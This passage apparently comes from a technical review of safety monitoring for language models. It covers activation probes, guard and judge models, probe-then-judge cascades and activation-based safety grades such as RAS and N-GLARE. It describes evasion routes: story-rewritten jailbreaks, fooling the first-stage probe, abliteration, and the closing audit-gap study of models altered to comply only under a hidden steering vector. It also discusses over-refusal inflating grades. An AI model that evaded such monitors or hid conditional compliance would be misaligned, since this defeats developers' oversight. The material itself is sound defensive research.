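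*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a classifier that uses activations with guard models fine-tuned from the same base models. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained probes and separate classifiers on the same prompts in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, tests probes against prompted Gemini models. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) compares judges' verdicts with probes on the judges' own activations.

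| Study | Labelled data | Underlying model | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Unequal: the new classifier trained on the benchmarks' own training data, and the guard models ran as released | Same | Similar |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Same 70,000 prompts | Unequal: the probes use the largest model, and most of the separate classifiers are smaller | Probes far cheaper |
| *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* | Unequal: about 3,200 labelled prompts for the probes, instructions only for the judges | Probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges of three sizes | Probes over 10,000 times cheaper |
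| Mukherjee and Sitaram | Unequal in the main test: human labels for the probes, none for the verdicts | Same | Similar |

### SIREN and the guard models

Jiao and colleagues' classifier, SIREN, combines activations from every layer. They built it in five steps:

1. Average the activations over all the tokens of a text, separately at each layer.
2. Train a linear probe on each layer, with a lasso penalty like MULI's.
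3. In each layer, keep the numbers with the largest weights until they make up a chosen share of the total weight, usually 60–90%. The researchers call these numbers "safety neurons".
4. Multiply each layer's safety neurons by a weight that depends on how well that layer's probe did on validation data.
5. Join the results into one long vector and train a small neural network on it.

If $f_l$ is the F1 score of the probe on layer $l$, the layer's weight is

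$$\alpha_l=\frac{f_l-f_{\min}}{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}$$

With F1 scores ranging from 0.60 to 0.80 across the layers, a layer that scores 0.70 gets a weight of 0.5, and the worst layer gets a weight of zero, which excludes it.

The next table shows macro F1 averaged over seven datasets. The last column gives SIREN's lead when the average excludes OpenAI's moderation dataset.

| Base model | Guard model | Guard's F1 | SIREN's F1 | Lead without OpenAI's dataset |
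|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama Guard 3 1B | 70.7 | 85.7 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B | 77.0 | 86.3 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 81.7 | 85.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3Guard 4B | 83.4 | 86.7 | 1.7 |

SIREN beat Llama Guard 3 by a wide margin. Its lead over the newer Qwen3Guard is small, and about half of that lead comes from one dataset. Qwen3Guard's score on that dataset depends heavily on whether it runs in strict or loose mode, so SIREN may have gained mostly by learning how strictly OpenAI's labellers judged harm. Both sizes of Qwen3Guard beat SIREN on ToxicChat and WildGuard.

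SIREN's precision and recall were also closer together than the guard models' on every dataset. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 95% of harmful items in SafeRLHF but 63% in Aegis. Jiao and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives language models a consistent concept of harm, which SIREN detects. A simpler explanation is that SIREN was trained on labels from each dataset, so its threshold could fit them. Latent Guard, which had only 200 labelled examples, mostly did worse than Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, so the amount and source of the labels probably matter a lot.

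A test on new data is therefore more informative. The Qwen3Guard team had built a benchmark called Think by giving harmful prompts to three reasoning models and having people label the reasoning. SIREN was not trained on any data from Think, yet it beat the guard models on all three reasoning models' output. For the 8-billion-parameter pair, its F1 was 11.2% higher on average, though this margin is over Llama Guard 3, the weaker of the two guard families. The results are good evidence that SIREN learned more than patterns specific to the seven datasets.

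SIREN could also score reasoning as a model wrote it, by averaging the activations up to the current token. It caught more harmful examples than a version of Qwen3Guard made for this purpose, but that is only an improvement if SIREN doesn't also interrupt more harmless reasoning.

SIREN seems to be competitive because it combines layers. On Qwen3 4B, the best single-layer probe reached an F1 of about 79%, below Qwen3Guard's average, and SIREN's combination of layers added about eight points. Selecting neurons mattered less. With the smaller Llama model, F1 was 84.0% with 571 of 32,706 neurons and 85.7% with no selection threshold.

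The claim that SIREN has 250 times fewer parameters is based only on the parameters it trains. SIREN trains 14 million parameters for Qwen3 4B, but getting the activations also requires running the full 4-billion-parameter model, which is extra computation unless the chatbot is itself Qwen3 4B.

Jiao and colleagues also estimate that a guard model needs about four times as much compute as SIREN, even if it writes a verdict of only four tokens and reuses its earlier calculations. That estimate looks too high, because with such reuse, writing four tokens after reading a 200-token text should add only about 2% to the compute used for reading. An engineer can also avoid the extra compute by reading the guard's probability for "unsafe" after one pass.

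### The same training data for probes and classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues wanted a cheaper way to block requests for help with biological weapons, because using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. They trained every classifier on the same synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, so differences in labelled data cannot explain their results.

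They tried three linear probes on the main model's activations. The first averages the activations over the whole prompt. The second, called an EMA probe, scores each token and keeps an exponential moving average:

$$\text{EMA}_t=0.5\,s_t+0.5\,\text{EMA}_{t-1}$$

Here $s_t$ is the token's score between 0 and 1, and the prompt's score is the highest value the average reaches. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains a harmful passage of 10 tokens with logits of 4, and the remaining tokens are harmless, with logits of −2. The passage raises the first probe's score only from 0.12 to 0.13, but it raises the EMA probe's score to 0.98. The third probe adds a question about biological weapons after the prompt and uses the last token's activations. The question is meant to make the model gather the relevant information at that token.

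They also copied the model's last layer and retrained only the copy to classify prompts. The classifier shares the rest of the computation with the chatbot, and the chatbot doesn't change.

The comparison used about 6,500 harmful prompts, around 2,500 of them from people who had attacked an earlier filter. The researchers measured detection at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%. An ordinary AUROC would have depended mostly on false positive rates too high for real use. The costs in the table are illustrative because the true ones would reveal confidential details of the models.

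| Classifier | Extra compute, as a share of the main model's | Detection comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on average activations | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| EMA probe | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | A separate classifier costing 25% |

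Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve on retraining one. The classifier trained from the entire largest model still performed best, so reusing activations saved compute but did not improve detection.

The results also don't show that activations are a better source of information than text. The probes used representations from the largest model, while the smaller classifiers had to form their own with far fewer parameters. On data like the training set, the partly retrained models had a higher loss than fully trained small models that did equally well on the test. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the larger model's representations generalise better to new kinds of prompt. A company that already has to run the large model gets this advantage for free, but the researchers acknowledge that it could also narrow the gap by training the small classifiers for longer.

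None of the attackers had targeted these probes. People who knew about them might find prompts that alter the chatbot's activations enough to evade detection and still get a harmful answer.

### Probes against prompted Gemini models

Long prompts are harder for probes than short ones, and Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of these probes on short prompts because including long ones multiplied the training cost by 22.

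An attention probe averages token scores using learned weights, which come from a softmax and so add up to 1. Suppose one harmful token has an attention score 8 higher than every other token. It gets 75% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 0.3% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, where it has almost no effect on the probe's output.

A new design called MultiMax takes the highest token score instead of the average. With several sets of learned weights, called heads, the score is

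$$f=\sum_{h}\max_j\; v_h\cdot y_j$$

where $y_j$ is the activation vector of token $j$ after a small neural network has processed it, and $v_h$ is the learned vector for head $h$. Extra harmless tokens can't dilute a maximum, but each one is another chance of a false alarm. One MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% of attacks in long prompts but flagged 7.8% of long harmless ones. A compromise, the rolling probe, averages the scores within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts.

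The researchers compared the probes with three Gemini models, which received written instructions and answered with a verdict. All values in the table are error rates. "Stories" are attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as narratives.

| Evaluator | False alarms on short ordinary prompts | Missed: long prompts | Missed: several turns | Missed: known jailbreaks | Missed: stories | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
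| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Rolling probe | 0.7% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
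| Linear probe on average activations | 1.1% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

The rolling probe did better than Flash on long prompts and known jailbreaks, but missed about twice as many stories and multi-turn attacks. Its training data included only 41 multi-turn conversations, which could explain part of that weakness. The results on stories are more worrying, because anyone can ask a language model to rewrite a request as a story.

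The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Flash and Pro have lower weighted errors than every probe, although the paper states that one probe outperforms all the language models. When the researchers counted missed attacks a fifth as heavily, a rolling probe had the lowest error at 0.87%, followed by Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%.

The ranking changed partly because the test was unequal. The researchers chose a new threshold for each probe to suit the new weights, but the language model judges gave only a written verdict, with no threshold to adjust. Using the probability of the verdict token would have let the researchers trade false alarms against missed attacks for the judges too. Eight other sets of instructions changed this trade-off, but none beat the original on both kinds of error.

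The researchers trained each probe 100 times with different random starting weights and kept the version with the lowest validation error, but the uncertainty is still too large to tell which of the best probes is ahead. Judging by the table, a good probe comes close to a prompted Flash model on this task, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

### Reading a judge's own activations

A developer with access to a judge's weights can use both the judge and a probe on its activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram asked 50 open-weight judges to pick the better of two replies, then trained probes on the activations the judges computed while choosing. Their full study covers 64 evaluators, including reward models, and measures agreement with human preferences, which are only partly about harm.

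The largest gain was on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, in which the reply that looks better is the worse one. The table compares three ways to predict the human choice: a classifier that uses only the lengths of the replies, the judges' verdicts averaged over both reply orders, and a probe on the judges' activations.

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.846 |
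| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.907 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.756 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.608 | 0.647 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.555 |

The probe was trained on labels from each benchmark, so it could have learned that the shorter reply in LLMBar is usually labeled better. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the effects of length and eight other surface features, its accuracy on LLMBar fell to 0.686. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.507. The activations therefore contained information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect, but these surface features accounted for much of the original gain.

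Across eight benchmarks, the probe's advantage over a single verdict was larger where length alone better predicted the human choice (a rank correlation of 0.90). On PKU-SafeRLHF, the benchmark in the table most closely related to harm, length barely predicted the human choice, and the probe beat the averaged verdict by about four percentage points.

The probe's advantage over the written rating disappeared on two sets of Indian-language tasks, where judges rated one reply at a time against a rubric. This format has no pair of replies, so neither their order nor a difference in their length can sway the judge. The probe's correlation with human scores was 0.017 higher than the written rating's on one set and 0.053 lower on the other. Each set had only 80 human scores, so a small benefit could have been missed.

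Most judges of harm also rate one reply at a time, so this null result is more relevant to them than the large gain on LLMBar. But apologies and storytelling can mislead a judge that sees a single reply, and the rubric tests don't show whether a probe would do better in those cases.

The comparison is fairer when the judge is also trained on labels. In one set of tests, average accuracy was 0.550 for the verdicts of prompted judges, 0.634 for a small probe, and 0.724 for judges fine-tuned on the same labels with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. This is reason to doubt that probes would beat guard models trained on equal data.

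When Mukherjee and Sitaram fully fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on 3,349 labels, its accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.659, while a probe trained on the same labels reached 0.753. They hadn't tuned the training settings, so better settings might have reversed the result. On the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in this test, the judge without fine-tuning was slightly more accurate than the probe, at 0.716 against 0.707.

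### Recognising a harmful request and still answering it

A model that recognises a prompt as harmful when asked to judge it may still answer it unsafely. In *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a language model to disguise harmful requests from AdvBench as ordinary tasks, producing 500 jailbreak prompts. They gave each prompt to seven models twice, once to answer and once to judge whether it was harmful. Qwen2.5 72B identified 100% of the prompts as harmful but replied safely to only 21%.

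Every prompt was harmful, so a model that answered "harmful" to everything would also have scored 100%. The test therefore measures recall but not false alarms. An earlier paper from the same group, *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), reports less extreme figures for smaller models. Qwen2.5 7B recognised 84% of prompts disguised by the same method and withstood 8%. All the Qwen models here date from 2024.

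This gap fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that recognising harm and producing it depend on largely different weights. A score based on the probability of a refusal would miss many of these prompts, because the model was about to answer them. Asking the same model directly whether they are harmful could catch them, though it would require another pass. A harmfulness probe might catch them too.

One remedy, described in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, is to instruct the model to check a request for harmful meaning, and for harm hidden inside an innocent task, before it replies. For Qwen2.5 7B, these instructions lowered the share of replies without a refusal phrase from 67% to 1%, averaged across seven attack methods. This needs no training, but the instructions must be added to every request.

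#### Evaluators as critics during training

Training can also use the model's own judgment as a reward. In SDGO, the model writes a reply and then judges both the request and the reply. If the request is harmful, a safe reply earns 1 point and a harmful one loses 1. If the request is harmless, a safe reply earns 0.5 and a harmful one loses 0.5. But a safe reply that doesn't suit the request loses points, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

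This training lowered the success rate of four known attacks on Qwen2.5 7B from 81% to 0%. On a separate set of requests, the success rate of an attack method absent from the training data fell from 32% to 4%. The refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 6%. Because the reward depends on the model's own classifications, harmful replies that it misclassifies as safe are still rewarded.

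A probe on a judge model can replace the judge's verdicts as a source of training labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled pairs of replies using a judge's verdicts, a probe on that judge, and people, then used DPO to train a small model on each set of labels. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the models matched human choices 46% of the time with verdict labels, 79% with probe labels and 83% with human labels. The test had only 80 pairs, and the gain on RewardBench 2 was only one to three percentage points. A probe trained on reliable human labels could similarly help replace a judge's harm labels, but only if it doesn't learn a shortcut from the human labels.

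Internal scores can also help find harmful examples in training data before a model learns from them. GradShield does this with the logits of two opening words. A probe could instead rank the examples by their activations, which would take less compute but miss examples that look harmless yet weaken refusals.

### Cascades when harm is rare

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of harmful prompts with a false positive rate of 1%. A million prompts then include 100 harmful ones, of which the probe flags 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct, or 0.9%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of harmful prompts,

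$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Blocking every flagged prompt would turn away more than a hundred harmless users for each harmful one. But the probe also reduces a million prompts to about ten thousand, few enough to check with an expensive judge. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the probe scores every prompt and only the doubtful ones go to the judge. Anthropic also used a cascade in its system for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

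The judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the probe. The table assumes the judge catches 90% of the harmful prompts it receives.

| Evaluator | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Probe, then a judge that wrongly flags 1% of what it receives | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Probe, then a judge that wrongly flags 14% of what it receives | 81 | 1,400 | 5.5% |

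The last row may be more realistic, because the harmless prompts that reach the judge are those the probe flagged. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of harmless questions about computer security.

In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the probe clears every prompt below one threshold and passes the rest to the judge. If $f$ is the share of harmless prompts that the probe passes on, the cost per prompt is

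$$C=C_{\text{probe}}+f\,C_{\text{judge}}$$

If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the judge and passes 5% of prompts on to it, the two together use 5.1% of the compute needed to judge every prompt. The researchers found that putting an EMA probe or a retrained layer in front of their best classifier reduced compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of detection. Some combinations did slightly better than the best classifier alone, because the first stage removed prompts that the second would have flagged by mistake.

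The Gemini researchers used two thresholds. Their cascade clears a prompt with a low probe score, blocks one with a high score and asks the judge only about those in between:

$$\text{decision}=\begin{cases}\text{harmless} & \text{if } s\le\tau_1\\ \text{judge's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1<s<\tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

This saves more calls to the judge, but the judge can no longer correct the probe's most confident false alarms. Such a cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error ranges overlap, so the reduction in error is less certain than the saving. The paper gives two figures for the share of prompts that went to Flash at the best setting, 8% and about 3%.

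In both designs, a harmful prompt that the probe clears never reaches the judge, so an attacker only has to fool the probe. Setting the lower threshold low reduces this risk but requires more calls to the judge.

In the example, an evaluator with 90% recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.009% to reach even 50% precision. The Gemini test set has 33,132 short ordinary prompts, so an evaluator with that rate would wrongly flag about three of them, too few to rank evaluators. Cunningham and colleagues' measure stops at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where about 8% of flags would be correct. These comparisons can show which evaluator makes the better first stage, but not whether any of them could safely block users by itself when harm is this rare.

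## Can internal signals grade the safety of a whole model?

Developers often need to compare many versions of one model, such as the checkpoints saved during fine-tuning. They usually grade each version by its attack success rate, which requires generating and judging a new set of replies every time. A grade computed from activations or token probabilities could take much less computation, and some of these grades need no replies at all.

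A signal that filters harmful texts well may still be useless for grading a model's safety. In Tian and colleagues' fine-tuned coding models, probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, but the models complied with nearly all of them.

### The distance between harmful and harmless prompts

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, presents a scanner called AMS that checks whether someone has altered a model's safety training. AMS uses 16 pairs of similar prompts for each of three concepts: harmful content, prompt injection and refusal. One pair asks how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. AMS finds the difference-of-means direction at the last token and computes

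$$\text{separation}=\frac{\mu^+-\mu^-}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the two groups' average positions along that direction and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread within a group. It tries layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth and keeps the largest separation. A model passes if its lowest separation across the three concepts is above 3.5, and a value below 2 counts as critical. If a trusted copy of the model is available, a second check requires a cosine above 0.8 between the two copies' directions and a change of less than 20% in separation.

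The table shows how different modifications affect the harmful-content measurements. "Abliteration" means removing the refusal direction from a model's weights.

| Model | Separation | Cosine with the original's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Base models and Dolphin models, trained on data without refusals | 0.5–1.4 | Not needed |
| Abliterated Llama 3.1 8B | 3.33 | 0.30 |
| Abliterated Gemma 2 9B | 4.54 | 0.84 |
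| DarkIdol, a Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to comply | 5.45 | Direction preserved |

DarkIdol complied with 97% of harmful requests, but neither check catches it. Messenger reports that the second check catches the Gemma model, but the model's cosine of 0.84 is above the stated limit, so only the change in separation could have triggered the check.

Messenger tested AMS on each of the 14 models using thresholds set on the other 13, and it correctly classified 10 as "intact" or "altered". Coin flips would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The separations are also very uncertain, as their 95% confidence intervals have a median width of 3.4, more than twice the distance between the "critical" and "pass" thresholds. Across the 14 models, separation had a correlation of −0.55 with compliance, but the rank correlation was only −0.42 and not statistically significant.

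AMS did correctly flag Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is labeled as an ordinary instruction-tuned model but complied with 95% of the harmful requests. Messenger attributes the separation to safety training. This conflicts with Tsatsos's finding that probes detect harmful prompts about equally well in base and tuned models. AMS may partly measure refusal, which a tuned model also represents at the last token of a prompt.

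JADR (Jacobian Assessment of Danger Recognition) also measures how well a model separates dangerous prompts from safe ones before the reply begins, but it uses words instead of a direction. It checks how well safety-related words distinguish the two kinds of prompt in J-space, the words that the Jacobian lens finds in a model's middle layers, and it requires no judge. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) reports a reduced version of the test on eight models. For the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2, the AUROC was 0.697 for the base version and 0.581 for the tuned one, so tuning appeared to weaken recognition of danger.

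That difference of 0.116 is hard to trust, because refitting the lens with different random seeds changed the tuned model's score by a similar amount (standard deviation 0.109). The published confidence interval, 0.535 to 0.624, averages the intervals from separate fits, so it leaves out this variation. The rerun also lacked 70 of the original safe prompts, which were not publicly available.

### Alignment with a trusted model's refusals

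In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) grade a model by comparing it with a trusted version from the same family. Their procedure, SafeVec, starts with the official instruction-tuned model. At each layer, they compute a refusal direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on 11 harmful prompts and on 11 safe ones. They then choose a range of layers by hand.

To grade another version, they run it on the 11 harmful prompts and on jailbreak versions of the same prompts. They average the cosines between its activations and the refusal directions, giving the two sets of prompts equal weight. The drop $d$ is the trusted model's average minus the new model's. The Refusal Alignment Score is

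$$\text{RAS}=\frac{100}{1+\exp\left[5\left(\gamma\,\frac{d}{b}-0.75\right)\right]}$$

Here $b$ is the median drop among calibration models whose attack success rate is at least 80%, and $\gamma$ corrects for differences between model families. Both come from models whose replies a judge has already labelled.

The official Llama 3.1 8B has an average cosine of 0.238. After Huang and colleagues partly removed its refusal direction in eight steps, the average was −0.116, a drop of 0.354. With $b=0.378$ and $\gamma=0.971$, this version's RAS is 31. The judge found that it complied with 82% of harmful requests, so RAS does not estimate the percentage of safe replies.

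On 18 models not used for calibration, RAS had a correlation of 0.93 with the judged refusal rate and ordered 83% of pairs correctly. At least eight of these models had been abliterated or "uncensored", judging by their names. A high correlation is easier to get when many models are extreme, so this result doesn't show that RAS can rank two ordinary fine-tuned versions of a model. For the six Gemma models, the correlation was 0.99, but RAS put three of the 15 pairs in the wrong order.

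The formula makes worse errors on the calibration data. Lexi, an uncensored Llama model, complied with 94% of harmful requests but gets a safety score of about 68. A Gemma model fine-tuned on reasoning examples complied with only 8%, compared with 23% for the official version. Yet the fine-tuned model scores about 86 and the official version scores 97.7. Every official model gets 97.7, regardless of its attack success rate, because its drop is zero by definition.

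RAS is fast once calibration is complete. Grading five Llama models with RAS took 907 seconds, while generating and judging their replies took 2,862. The 907 seconds exclude the time needed to test the official model and the seven calibration models. If testing each of these takes as long as testing a new model, RAS saves time only from the eleventh new model onwards.

#### Does refusing everything improve the grade?

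A model that refuses too much can get a better refusal-based grade. Suppose fine-tuning moves a model's activations further along the refusal direction for every prompt, and the model begins to refuse requests for recipes and homework help. Its RAS would rise, because the final score uses only harmful prompts. Its attack success rate would fall to zero, so the higher score would look correct when compared with judged replies.

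Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't measure over-refusal and recommend testing for over-refusal separately. AMS is less exposed to this problem because it compares the averages for harmful and harmless prompts, and subtracting one from the other cancels any shift common to both groups.

### Following a conversation

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, grade models by how their activations change over a conversation. They use four kinds of conversation: benign ones ($B$), jailbreak attempts ($J$), the same attempts with every reply replaced by a standard refusal ($R$), and conversations that repeat the harmful request openly ($P$). The method works as follows:

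1. Run the model on each conversation and save the last token's activations just before each reply. Average them within the lower, middle and upper layers.
2. Treat the saved points as a path, and measure progress along it from 0 to 1 by distance travelled.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the few directions in which activations for benign conversations vary most. These directions define a flat "benign" region.
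4. At each point, compute the turning angle between the path's next step and the direction that leads straight away from the benign region. An angle of 0° means the path is heading directly away, 90° that it is moving parallel to the region, and 180° that it is returning.
5. Divide the paths into slices by progress, and compare the angles from two kinds of conversation in each slice.

The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions $P_1$ and $P_2$ with average $M$, it is

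$$\text{JS}(P_1,P_2)=\tfrac12\text{KL}(P_1\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\text{KL}(P_2\,\|\,M)$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If 70% of the angles in jailbreak conversations are below 90° and only 30% of those in benign ones are, a comparison using just these two bins gives 0.12. Adding up the slices gives the Jensen–Shannon separability, or JSS. The final grade combines two ratios:

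$$\text{proxy}=\tfrac12\,\frac{\text{JSS}(J,B)}{\text{JSS}(P,B)}+\tfrac12\,\frac{\min_s\text{JSS}_s(J,R)}{\max_s\text{JSS}_s(J,R)}$$

The first ratio is high if jailbreak attempts differ from benign conversations nearly as much as open requests do. The second is high if the difference between the jailbreak conversation and its refused version lasts for the whole conversation.

Lin and colleagues compared a proxy score for more than 40 models with the models' average results on 21 red-team tests, which simulate attacks on a model. They report that the two rankings agree closely within model families and somewhat less as more models are added. Their table shows that the proxy can be far off across families. One model averages about 87 on the red-team tests and has a proxy score of 0.16, while another averages about 41 and has a score of 0.27.

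The ratios may be the cause, because they discard the size of the separation. If a model becomes worse at distinguishing openly harmful requests from benign conversations, $\text{JSS}(P,B)$ falls and the first ratio rises. A tiny but constant difference between $J$ and $R$ gives the second ratio its maximum value of 1.

The ranking of models also depends on which conversations are used. When Lin and colleagues switched between four jailbreak datasets, the average Kendall correlation between the resulting rankings was 0.54. If there are no ties, about 23% of model pairs changed order from one dataset to another, on average.

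N-GLARE may be more useful for following one model through training. In most runs that used DPO to weaken a model's safety, JSS changed several steps before the refusal rate did. In runs that strengthened safety, it also tended to change before the refusal rate, but at about the same time as the rate of unsafe replies. JSS may therefore not give early warning of a change in harmful output, even when it changes before the refusal rate.

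Lin and colleagues estimate that their method uses less than 1% of the resources that red-teaming does. They count a whole pass over a conversation turn as one token, which exaggerates the saving in tokens, but the method also took far less time.

### Grades from probabilities

A single reply shows only one of the many that a model might have written. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, therefore estimate how harm is distributed over the possible first tokens. For each prompt $x$, they take the 100 most likely first tokens, force the reply to begin with each in turn, and sample 100 continuations. A token's branch score $h_x(v)$ is the share of continuations that a judge marks as harmful. They summarise the scores in two ways:

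$$\text{DHS}=\sum_v \pi(v\mid x)\,h_x(v),\qquad \text{AHS}=\frac1K\sum_v h_x(v)$$

Here $\pi(v\mid x)$ is the probability of first token $v$ under the sampling settings, and $K$ is the number of tokens tested. Suppose a model begins with "I" 90% of the time, "Sure" 6% of the time and "Here" 4% of the time. Its continuation is never harmful after "I", but is harmful 80% of the time after "Sure" and 60% of the time after "Here". DHS is then 0.07 and AHS is 0.47. The model rarely produces harmful text in ordinary use, but an attacker who can choose its first word has a good chance of success.

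Zhou and Wang examined plain harmful requests for which the most likely opening never led to a harmful reply. At least one other opening led to a harmful reply at least half the time for 53% of these requests with Gemma 3 12B, 68% with Gemma 4 31B and 35% with Qwen3.8 27B. Many of the 100 openings are very unlikely, so these figures don't estimate ordinary risk. On plain requests, Gemma 4 had a DHS of 0.035 and an AHS of 0.142.

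If the tested tokens include every possible opening, DHS equals the expected attack success rate under the same judge. The method adds detail about where the harm lies, but it still relies on the judge's yes-or-no verdicts. The judge, Qwen3.8 27B, was also one of the three models tested, which could bias the comparison. With 100 requests in ten versions each, the procedure requires up to ten million judged replies per model.

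#### Estimating rare failures

Very rare failures create a different problem. If a model complies with a request once in 10,000 attempts, a developer who samples 1,000 replies will probably see no failures. Developers can get a better estimate by mixing the model with a less safe copy, such as an abliterated one. At each token, they combine the two models' logits:

$$z_\alpha=\alpha\,z_{\text{original}}+(1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{weakened}}$$

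They sample replies at several values of $\alpha$, have a judge measure the compliance rate at each, and extend the trend to $\alpha=1$, the original model. If the rates are 10% at $\alpha=0.4$, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.8, their logarithms lie on a straight line, which predicts 0.01% at $\alpha=1$.

A straight line is plausible because mixing logits multiplies powers of the two models' probabilities:

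$$p_\alpha(v)\propto p_{\text{original}}(v)^{\alpha}\,p_{\text{weakened}}(v)^{1-\alpha}$$

Apart from the normalizing factor, the log-probability of a single reply is linear in $\alpha$. But the compliance rate sums the probabilities of many replies, so its logarithm need not be linear.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the original model has a type of failure that is no more common in its weakened copy. Suppose the original also writes harmful instructions as stories 0.05% of the time, and mixing leaves this rate unchanged. The measured rates become 10.05%, 1.05% and 0.15%. A line fitted to them predicts about 0.017%, but the true rate is 0.06%, more than three times as high.

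### What are the grades validated against?

Removing the judge from the calculation doesn't remove it from the evidence that the grade works.

| Grade | Judge needed to compute it? | Evidence for its accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AMS | No | Refusal phrases in replies to 20 harmful requests |
| RAS | Yes, for the official and calibration models | Judged attack success rates of 18 other models |
| N-GLARE | No | Average scores on 21 red-team tests |
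| DHS and AHS | Yes, for every continuation | The same judge's verdicts on other continuations |
| Extrapolation from mixed logits | Yes, for every sampled reply | Requires a judged rate from many replies by the original model |

A high correlation with an unreliable measure says less than it seems to. Let $r_{GJ}$ be the correlation between a grade and the judged success rate, and $r_{JH}$ the correlation between the judged rate and the rate that careful human labels would give. The correlation between the grade and the human rate must then lie in the range

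$$r_{GJ}\,r_{JH}\pm\sqrt{(1-r_{GJ}^2)(1-r_{JH}^2)}$$

RAS has an $r_{GJ}$ of 0.934. If $r_{JH}$ were 0.8, the correlation between RAS and human labels could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.96. Huang and colleagues don't report $r_{JH}$ for their models. To estimate it, people would have to label replies from each of a range of models, including badly fine-tuned ones, whose nonsense a judge may mistake for harm.

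Messenger's phrase matching searches the first 250 characters of each reply for a refusal, so it measures refusal rather than harm.

### The audit gap

Even perfect labels for a model's replies would not show how easily someone could make the model unsafe. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) defines the "audit gap" as the difference between the safety that passive tests show and the weakness that tampering reveals. To prove that such a gap can exist, the researchers altered three small chat models so that each refused as usual but complied when they added one fixed vector to its activations at a middle layer. The vector's length was 6% of the activations' average length.

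The altered models passed the same passive tests as the originals. They were no more likely to comply with direct harmful requests, and jailbreaks did not consistently work better on them. A probe trained on each original model to distinguish refusal from compliance gave almost identical results on the altered one. The researchers then tampered with both versions. Each cell in the table below gives the original model's result first and the altered model's second.

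| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to direct requests | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
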